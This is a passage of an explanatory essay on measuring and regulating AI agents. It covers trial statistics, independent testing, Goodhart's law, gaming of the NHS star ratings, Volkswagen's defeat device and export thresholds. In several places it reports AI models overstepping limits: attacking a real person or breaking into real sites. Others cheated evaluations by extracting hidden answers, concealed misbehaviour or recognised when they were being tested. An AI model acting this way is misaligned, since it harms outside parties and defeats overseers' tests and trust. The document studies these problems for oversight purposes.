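A regulator needs both kinds of scenario. For the invoice agent, the main set could be a random sample of real invoice tasks with the names changed, which would let her estimate how often the agent oversteps in ordinary work. The second set could be a hundred stressful situations, like the exposed password and urgent deadline suggested earlier. These would show what the agent does under pressure, but to estimate how often it would overstep that way at work, she would also need to know how often such situations occur there.

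### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the regulator decides, for reasons of the kind discussed in the previous section, that serious oversteps must occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If an agent's true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a serious overstep is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

To be 95% confident, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

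*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures.

A rule of "3,000 trials and no failures" would be hard on good developers. An agent whose true rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, would still have about a 26% chance of at least one serious overstep and would fail. The regulator can make the test fairer by allowing a few failures in a longer run:

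| Serious oversteps allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 74% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 97% |

Both versions give an agent exactly at the limit only a 5% chance of passing. The extra 3,300 trials reduce the developer's risk that an agent within the limit will fail by chance, without weakening the standard.

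The trials also have to be independent. A model that faced all 100 of AISI's scenarios, five times each, produced 500 runs. If it had no failures, the formula would give a bound of 0.6%. But runs of the same scenario probably resemble each other. If all five always had the same outcome, the test would effectively contain 100 trials, and the bound would be 3%. Running 3,000 different tasks once each is therefore better than running 600 tasks five times each.

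Testers must also decide in advance when to stop. Otherwise, a developer could keep testing until it got a lucky run of results and report only that run, which would make the bound meaningless. AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise enough, which could save a lot of money.

To pass, a system might then need to make no more than 2 serious oversteps in 6,300 ordinary tasks, make minor oversteps in fewer than 1% of those tasks, and handle at least 90% of the invoices correctly. The invoice requirement, like the adult panel in the packaging test, is there to ensure that the product is still usable.

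### Who runs the test?

The developer can run the trials most cheaply, but it has the most to lose from a bad result. The regulator could write the definition, the severity scale and the pass mark, and pay an independent laboratory to choose the scenarios and run them. The laboratory would have to keep the scenarios secret until the test was over, because otherwise the developer could train its agent to pass them.

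An outside tester needs enough time with a model and enough access to it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra before its release and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were weak evidence, because the testing was short and Astra frequently showed signs of recognising the tests. A regulator who wanted 6,300 trials would have to give the testing laboratory a legal right to enough time, and to the agent both with and without its outer safeguards.

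The laboratory must also be able to contain the agent. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told some models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The name of the exercise's fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Testing the invoice agent in a simulated office would be much safer than testing it in a real one.

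Finally, somebody has to score the records. AISI used AI models as judges, refined their instructions and had people check the results. With 6,300 records to read, a regulator would probably have to do the same. She could have two people independently score a few hundred records chosen at random, and have the definition revised if they often disagreed with each other or with the AI judge. This checks reliability, which is whether different scorers get the same result.

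### Rates that testing cannot reach

Under the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate below 1 in a million takes 3 million clean trials. Invoice tasks are short and cheap, but tests of dangerous abilities often are not. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against a simulated company network took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and 3 million would cost about $500 million.

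Two papers from 1993 established that this is a basic limit for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the failure rates that regulators demand of aircraft controls. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, the test would take 34 years, and any significant change to the software would mean starting again.

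Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the testing. One was to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority's output. This would help only if the versions failed independently, because their failure rates could then be multiplied, as aircraft makers do with independent parts. Experiments had shown that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so developers cannot assume independence and would have to test the combination directly, which takes as long as before. An AI agent and an AI monitor built on similar models could easily have the same weakness.

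Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, showed that someone with no strong prior opinion who has seen a system run for a certain time without failing should give it only about an even chance of lasting as long again. More generally, after *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next *m* also have none is roughly *n*/(*n* + *m*). An agent that has passed 3,000 trials has about a 50% chance of passing the next 3,000. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, its chance of getting through the first day without failing is about 0.03%.

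Other evidence can help, such as mathematical proofs, the quality of the development process or the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any of it was strong enough to make up for the limits of testing at the most extreme levels of reliability. They advised being wary of systems whose safety depends on software being that reliable.

Campos and colleagues' paired indicators partly solve this problem. A laboratory could run 3,000 ordinary tasks and find no attempt at an unauthorised login, then order the agent to attempt 3,000 such logins and find that the developer's lock stops them all. The first result supports a bound of 1 in 1,000 on how often the agent tries, and the second supports the same bound on how often the lock fails. Together they support a bound of about 1 in a million on successful unauthorised logins, with at least 90% confidence, after 6,000 trials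 instead of 3 million. The calculation holds only if the ordered attempts are as ingenious as the ones the agent would make on its own, because the lock has to work when the agent has already gone wrong.

### Is the test measuring restraint?

All these calculations assume that the trials measure what the regulator cares about, which is called construct validity. One check is whether different tests of the same property agree. They don't for Astra, which did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying in scope on AISI's test but much better on OpenAI's tests. In one of those, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted easier targets that were off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

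The tests may have given different results because they used different temptations. OpenAI planted two services inside the test setup, while AISI's scenarios offered a route through strangers' software. OpenAI had also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, and that training may have carried over to one temptation better than to the other. Either way, "staying in scope" may be several separate habits rather than one quality. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on two planted targets provides limited evidence about other tasks. A regulator who had used either test alone would have been overconfident in ranking the two models.

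A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better because it is watched, but it may also attack freely because it believes its targets aren't real, which makes its score look too bad. Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued in July, often described the real person it was targeting as simulated. It was wrong, so a tester can't dismiss an overstep just because the model thought it was in a simulation.

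An agent may say that an action is not allowed and still take it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared what models answered with what they did. The researchers recreated the July incident in a simulation and edited the summary that the model used as its memory of earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information which indicated that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run that the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

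Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they had stated that attacking would hurt real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test. Most of these models would have done well on a written exam about the rules, and their marks would have revealed little about their conduct.

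### Anthropic's first safety levels

The same kind of check can expose problems in a whole company policy. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, from narrow systems such as chess programs at level 1 to models at level 4 and above that might exceed the best humans in some areas of concern. Kasirzadeh treated the levels as a measurement model, which uses things people can observe to estimate something they can't. Here the observations were test results and the attempts of "red teams" to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the thing being estimated was catastrophic risk.

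Several of her objections concern the definition. The policy counted a catastrophe only if one AI model directly caused it, so it left out disasters that several models caused together, though each seemed safe, and disasters that AI helped bring about through an arms race. It set the scale of a catastrophe at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no rigorous argument for those figures. It also had not yet worked out what level 4 and above required.

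The indicator can also be wrong, because a red team can find only what its members have the skill and imagination to look for, and a real attacker may have more of both. If the team misses something, the developer assigns the model too low a level and protects it too little. Kasirzadeh wanted developers to bear some responsibility, perhaps financial, for that error.

Anthropic could reasonably have answered that a narrow definition is easier to test. A company can examine its own model, but nobody knows how to run an experiment on an arms race, and Kasirzadeh concedes that simulating such long chains of cause and effect would be enormously complex. A narrow measure does little harm if everyone remembers how narrow it is, but it becomes a problem when an official takes "level 2" to describe the total danger from AI.

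### What a failed attack proves

Developers usually assume that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability cannot cause the related harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true for that to follow. The testers must have thought of every important route to the harm. They must also have drawn out the model's full ability, which they may not have done if they used poor tools or the model deliberately underperformed. And success at the test task must be necessary for the real harm. For example, a model that fails to trick an employee into revealing a password could still cause the harm if it can find the password in an old email.

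To forecast what future models will be able to do, developers often watch for a milder ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the milder ability does come first, and early enough for someone to notice it and stop.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both took over AISI's simulated company network in every run they completed, which leaves little doubt that they have considerable hacking ability. But a configuration error had let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, and no human defenders were watching. The result therefore demonstrates a bit less than the test was designed to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and an official can learn much less from those failures about what Sol could do with better tools or a larger budget.

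Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, to have outside experts review them, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also argue that many of the assumptions cannot be justified well at present, especially for AI systems that act on their own, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly might have to stop most frontier development. Under a milder version, the regulator could limit what a developer may claim. After the invoice trials, the developer could state that its agent seriously oversteps in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks like the ones in the sample. It would need new evidence to claim the same about payroll, or about an agent that had learned to recognise the simulated office.

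## What happens to a measure once compliance depends on it?

Suppose a developer may sell its invoice agent only if the agent passes 3,000 trial tasks in a simulated office. The developer now has a reason to raise the score in whatever way costs least, even if that leaves customers no safer. For example, it might train the agent on tasks that closely resemble the trials.

After Britain tried to control inflation through targets for the money supply, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". Economists call this Goodhart's law. As Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, people change what they do when they know that somebody will use the resulting data to control them. A measure can also fail because technology has changed, even when nobody is trying to beat it.

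### Purpose, text and effect

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, covers both kinds of failure. It starts from an experiment in which OpenAI researchers wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in a video game. They rewarded the agent for scoring points, which was easier to program than rewarding it for its place in the race. The agent learned to drive in tight circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, and never finished the course.

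A law can go wrong in the same way. It has a purpose, a text that often relies on a proxy, and an effect once officials and courts apply it. Governance misspecification occurs when the proxy allows the effect to diverge from the purpose. An over-inclusive rule covers conduct unrelated to its purpose. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park is over-inclusive if its purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, because it also keeps out electric cars. An under-inclusive rule misses conduct that is relevant to its purpose. The same ban would be under-inclusive if its purpose were to stop loud music, because people could still carry in loudspeakers.

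The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", which was too narrow to cover Soviet missiles designed to enter an orbital path but come down before completing a full circuit. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the definition.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by using a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Read literally, this covers an employee who checks social media at work against company policy. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer rules before the courts narrowed the law's meaning. If a regulator copied this wording for AI agents, an agent that ignored a website's small print would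 count the same as one that used a stolen password, so the total would be a poor measure of harm.

Some mismatch between a measure and its goal is worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but people can follow it and police can enforce it much more easily than a rule to "drive safely".

### The limit on supercomputers

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of powerful computers that other countries might use to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It identified them by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). These were the main limits, which from 1996 applied to countries such as China and Russia:

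| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| About the end of 2000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The Institute for Law & AI dates the limit of 85,000 to 2000, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), published that December by Congress's audit office, gives 28,000 as the current limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records the last increase in the table. The limit rose almost a thousandfold over about eleven years, doubling roughly once a year.

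These increases do not by themselves show that the policy had failed. According to GAO, the Commerce Department thought the limit should stay above the speed of computers that buyers could easily get elsewhere. As ordinary computers improved, a fixed limit would have cost American companies sales without stopping buyers from getting those computers. The limit still seemed to have some effect in 1998. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony, based on a report from that year, suggested that the countries of concern could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

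The measure failed when engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set in August 2000. Nobody needed an export licence for the separate machines. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS had become an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence. An advisory committee examined three alternatives, but none dealt with clusters, because each measured one machine at a time.

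Clusters were harder to run than to build, so the controls may still have caused some inconvenience. But a national laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". The government kept raising the limit anyway, and GAO found the 2002 increase "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) records that officials had switched to another measure of speed, weighted teraflops, by June 2006.

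Clustering was mostly ordinary technical progress, but companies have also designed products around export limits. In October 2022 the US required licences to export certain advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its best chips to fall within the rules and sold the new versions there. A year later the Commerce Department banned those too, using an emergency procedure to bring the rule into force in less than a week.

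### Counting the operations that train a model

AI laws again use computation as a proxy, but they measure the total operations used to train a model instead of a machine's speed. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup>. Legislators wanted these thresholds to pick out the few models capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe.

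Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that this proxy is already weakening. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the American threshold when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If most of those are ordinary by the standards of their day, the rule will cover too many models.

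A compute threshold can at the same time start to miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose better methods halve the operations needed each year, and a model with some dangerous ability takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today. In two years, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the American threshold. In five years, it would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is also below the European one.

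A developer can also avoid a large training run by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Newer "reasoning" models do much of their computation after training, when they answer questions. A threshold based on training computation would not distinguish between two models that took the same number of operations to train, even if one used a hundred times more computation on each answer and solved much harder problems.

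The AI thresholds are less fragile than the supercomputer limit in one way, because crossing them triggers further duties rather than a ban. In Europe, a developer can also argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can amend the threshold. Maldonado would prefer a definition based on capabilities. That would be closer to the purpose of the rules but easier to manipulate, because a model can deliberately underperform on a capability test, while a developer would struggle to hide that it had run thousands of chips for months.

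### Stars for English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) provides some of the best evidence on what people do when their jobs depend on a measure. From 2001 to 2005, the government published annual ratings of zero to three stars for NHS organisations (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, but a few "key targets", many of them about waiting times, mattered most. Managers of organisations that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs.

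Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. Once the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst service reported reaching nearly 70%.

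Bevan and Hood also found many ways in which staff met a target without achieving its purpose:

- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering.
- Patients had to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, so staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

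The eye clinic's reported waiting times could have been perfectly accurate. The harm fell on patients whose waits did not count.

### How anyone could tell

Bevan and Hood found several signs that the figures were misleading, including the distribution of ambulance response times. If nobody alters the times, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Some services instead reported a large spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. An official inspection body concluded that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

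In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at 3.

No one audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. In the scattered studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. They call the missing checks an "audit hole" and note that a government that has promised shorter waits has little incentive to fill it.

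A regulator could look for similar patterns in trials of AI agents. If the rule allowed two serious oversteps in 6,300 tasks, and dozens of developers reported exactly two but none reported three, she should ask to see the records. She could also ask the companies whose systems the agents might enter whether they had noticed any oversteps.

### A car that passed only in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software could detect the test. A laboratory test follows a fixed pattern of speeds with the steering wheel almost still, unlike ordinary driving. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. After American regulators exposed the deception in September 2015, Volkswagen said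 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The emissions limit was clear, the instruments were accurate and any laboratory could repeat the result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions only because they fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit.

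Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because developers train models by rewarding them for doing well on tasks that often resemble tests.

### What a perfect score could mean

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that this ability limits what its tests of the model's behaviour can show. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did. Testers can look for such signs in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

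Agents can also try to find out how a test is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

OpenAI then built a test of staying in scope, informed by that incident, and cited Astra's perfect score on it when announcing its "most aligned model". Bevan and Hood describe four things that a good result can mean when managers know the target, and all four apply to an agent with no recorded oversteps:

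- It really does respect its limits.
- It respects them in the situations that the trials cover but does worse elsewhere.
- It obeys the wording of the rule and defeats its purpose, for example by getting another program to log in on its behalf.
- It oversteps but conceals the fact.

The score alone is not enough to tell these apart. Similarly, METR (2026) found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, because this suggested that OpenAI could catch worse behaviour too. METR might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since it could have learned to avoid detection.

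### Eleven hours or 270?

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs.

Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

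| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

If a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, Sol would have been exempt under the first estimate and covered under the other two. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. But a regulator worried about models escaping control has reason to care about skill at finding holes in a test environment, and METR's rule counts that skill as inability. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

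METR considered none of the three figures robust. The measure had become too uncertain to settle how Sol compared with its rivals, so METR relied on judgement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead.

Tests can also be faulty before anyone games them. SWE-bench Verified, once a leading test of coding ability, consists of 500 real software problems for models to fix, with automatic checks of each answer. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about one in six of the whole set, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Flawed checks make scores too low while prior exposure makes them too high, and the two errors need not cancel out. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark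 "Flawed".

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. In November 2026, METR revised its tasks, adding much longer ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of the results useful. Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics, so a benchmark made only of such work may overstate how well models do other work.

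### A gamed target can still help

None of this proves that regulators should do without targets. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, where Bevan works, had "no doubt" that targets and the threat of punishment had worked in England, because managers concentrated on waiting times, which fell sharply.

REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of research, describes the United Kingdom's four health services as very similar except in how governments ran them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish star ratings or punish managers as England did. In March 2003 they reported that 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on their waiting lists had waited more than a year for hospital admission, while England reported almost none.

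Those are official figures, so they may partly reflect gaming, but patient surveys also point to real progress. The share of emergency patients who said they had left within four hours rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, though patients don't always remember times accurately and the official figure was much higher.

A regulator could reasonably accept a similar bargain for common oversteps by AI agents. If a target halves the true rate of oversteps, customers are better off even if developers report a 90% cut. The bargain is worse for catastrophic risks. A misleading pass could lead officials to allow a release they would otherwise have stopped, and one such mistake could outweigh years of small gains. For those risks, a poor measure may be more dangerous than admitting openly that nobody can measure them yet.

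### Keeping some of the test secret

Bevan and Hood recommend telling organisations the general standard and the procedure but leaving them with some uncertainty about the monitoring. Drivers may know where speed cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on. Publishing the pass mark for AI agents while keeping the trial scenarios secret would work the same way.

Fresh questions also help when a model may have seen the test problems before. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, OpenAI worried that the material had appeared in Astra's training data. The company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is stronger evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

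But a secret scenario can still look like a test. Volkswagen's software would have detected a laboratory test even if engineers had never seen the exact sequence of speeds. Europe responded to the scandal by adding emissions tests on real roads from 2017. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to check a random sample of its real work, with the customer's consent. This would catch some oversteps only after they had happened, so it is better suited to minor oversteps than to disasters.

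Testers can also protect a measure by keeping it out of training. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise models for what they write in their private reasoning. A model penalised for writing "this looks like a test" might stop writing it but still notice when it is being tested. The reasoning is useful evidence partly because nobody has trained the model to make it look good.

### More measures, from different sources

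Using several measures makes it harder to improve one by neglecting everything else. A target for follow-up eye appointments would have exposed the clinic that cancelled them. But English hospitals already had about 50 kinds of target. Bevan and Hood cite a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion if important parts of the work remain unmeasured.

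An additional measure is probably more useful if it comes from a different source. The patient surveys were revealing because hospital managers did not produce them. If a developer reports unauthorised logins, numbers of helper agents and missing entries in final reports, it could make the same mistake in all three, or bias all three in its own favour. A customer's security log is a better check on the reported logins than the developer's other two measures are.

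### Writing the purpose into the rule

A purpose clause states in the law itself what a rule is for. Such a clause could have helped with the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated digital recorders but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the music industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the device. The judges recognised that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they followed its wording. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that a clause telling courts to interpret every provision in line with its purpose would bind even judges who normally stick to the text, though it admits there is little evidence on how well such clauses work.

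A law limiting what AI agents may do could state that the limit protects the owners of systems that agents might enter without permission. A court could then treat a login through a helper program as exceeding the limit. Stating this purpose would not help with a model that behaves well only in tests, because the test results would be misleading however the law was worded. For that problem, legislators could borrow from American emissions law, which bans "defeat devices" that weaken pollution controls outside tests. Since an AI model may acquire such behaviour by accident, developers should have to look for it as well as not build it in.

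### Auditing the measure

Regulators can also pay auditors to check both the measure and the companies it covers. The auditors could compare the results with other evidence, look for suspicious patterns and rescore a sample of the records. The audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults that scores alone could not have revealed, and GAO explained in its work on supercomputers why raising the limit again would not help. Scheduled reviews of a whole regulation can serve a similar purpose, though agencies often treat them as a formality.

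The auditor must be free to publish bad news. In the Soviet economy, supervisors often helped factories to game their targets, because good figures made the supervisors look successful too. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was much more independent, but it relied on confidential information from OpenAI, whose legal and communications teams had to approve the report. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator that relied on such an evaluation would need to give its auditor a legal right to see the records and publish conclusions without the developer's approval.

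## What can a regulator require when it has no measurable target?

A regulator who has no measure she trusts can still require developers to manage their own risks, or state a broad duty and fill in the details later. She can make developers prove that a product is safe before they release it. Or she can leave the question of what is safe enough to private verifiers, standards bodies, courts and insurers. In most of these arrangements somebody still decides how much risk is acceptable, but later or out of public view. Strict liability comes closest to avoiding that decision.

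### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A regulator may also be tempted to name the result in loose terms and trust firms to achieve it. New Zealand tried this with houses. A 1991 law replaced detailed local building rules with a national code that mostly stated outcomes. Walls, for example, had to give "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside. The government published some designs that automatically complied, but a builder could use any other design that satisfied the local council or a licensed private certifier.

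During the 1990s many builders switched to smooth, Mediterranean-style cladding, left off the eaves that had kept rain away from the walls, and used untreated framing timber. Water got in behind the cladding, could not drain or dry, and rotted the frames. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. Its estimates ranged from 22,000 to 89,000 homes, because homes with rot inside the walls are hard to count.

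Compliance was also hard to inspect. A wall that will leak in five years looks much like a sound one when an inspector visits, and the code had no test for "adequate". Private certifiers depended on builders for their income. Peter May, a political scientist who studied the case in 2003, concluded that the system had given builders flexibility without enough accountability for the results.

The government responded by being more specific. It required treated timber again, ended private certification, and published a scoring system for wall designs. A designer adds up points for features such as wind exposure, extra storeys, narrow eaves and complicated decks. Walls with higher scores need more protection, such as a drained gap behind the cladding. An inspector can check all of these features on a drawing, but they are only proxies for whether the house will leak.

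New Zealand's officials could not properly define, measure or monitor the result they wanted, which a performance standard requires them to do. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) describes the case for performance-based regulation as still largely theoretical. Coglianese and colleagues had earlier found no systematic study comparing performance-based rules with other kinds, after asking the experts at their workshop, searching the literature and writing to an international mailing list.

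Some of those experts thought that rules prescribing a design might be better where the stakes are high and a known technology works well. A few controls on AI agents may qualify, such as a payment lock that needs a manager's code. A regulator could require that control and add an "equivalency clause", which lets developers use an alternative if they show that it works at least as well. The regulator could then compare the alternative with the required control, without naming an acceptable number of bad payments. But several participants warned that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf", because nobody may know how much safety the prescribed design delivers.

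### Requiring a company to manage its risks

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that management-based regulation suits AI better than fixed limits do. An official writing a fixed limit has to know in advance which actions or results to control, and AI systems have too many uses and change too quickly for that. If she bans developers from using race as a variable, for instance, a model might discriminate by postcode instead.

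Under Coglianese and Crum's approach, a company would keep checking and revising its plan. Officials could inspect the records, and outside auditors could review the plan. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the person supervising it was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night.

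Similarly, if the developer's plan for the invoice agent never mentioned passwords in old emails, an inspector could call the plan deficient without saying how often an agent may use such passwords.

There is some evidence that such rules work. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear studied 14 American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Using data on about 31,000 factories, she found that releases fell further at those covered by these laws than at others. At least one of the laws, in Massachusetts, did not require companies to carry out their plans.

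A likely reason that planning alone would cut pollution is that a factory has paid for the chemicals it wastes, so a manager who is forced to examine the waste may find savings. An AI developer has less to gain from examining its agent's behavior, because when the invoice agent oversteps, it mainly harms the customer whose system it enters. The factories also reported the pollution figures themselves, so the figures could contain the kinds of misreporting found in English hospitals.

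The other main result that Coglianese and Crum cite comes from food safety. American regulators require juice producers to plan for and control contamination, and Travis Minor and Matt Parrett reported in 2017 that illnesses linked to juice fell after the rule. But the rule also sets a numerical target, requiring producers to treat juice so that the most resistant relevant germ is reduced at least 100,000-fold. The fall in illness is therefore evidence for combining a plan with a numerical target, and regulators of AI agents have no equivalent target.

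Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that good results are never guaranteed. They also want the regulator to ask whether the company's objective matches her own. A social media company could run a careful process and still train its algorithm to maximise viewing time, regardless of how that affects teenagers. The regulator can object to that objective only if she knows what she wants instead.

A management-based rule lets a regulator work with a less precise idea of what she wants. An inspector doesn't need an acceptable rate of oversteps to see that a plan ignores an obvious hazard, or that a company found a problem in March and had done nothing by June. The rule helps much less when she has to compare two thorough plans that accept very different risks. Coglianese and Crum would demand more from companies with bad records, such as frequent monitoring or official approval of the plan, but an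 official who approves a plan accepts whatever risk remains under it.

### Starting with principles

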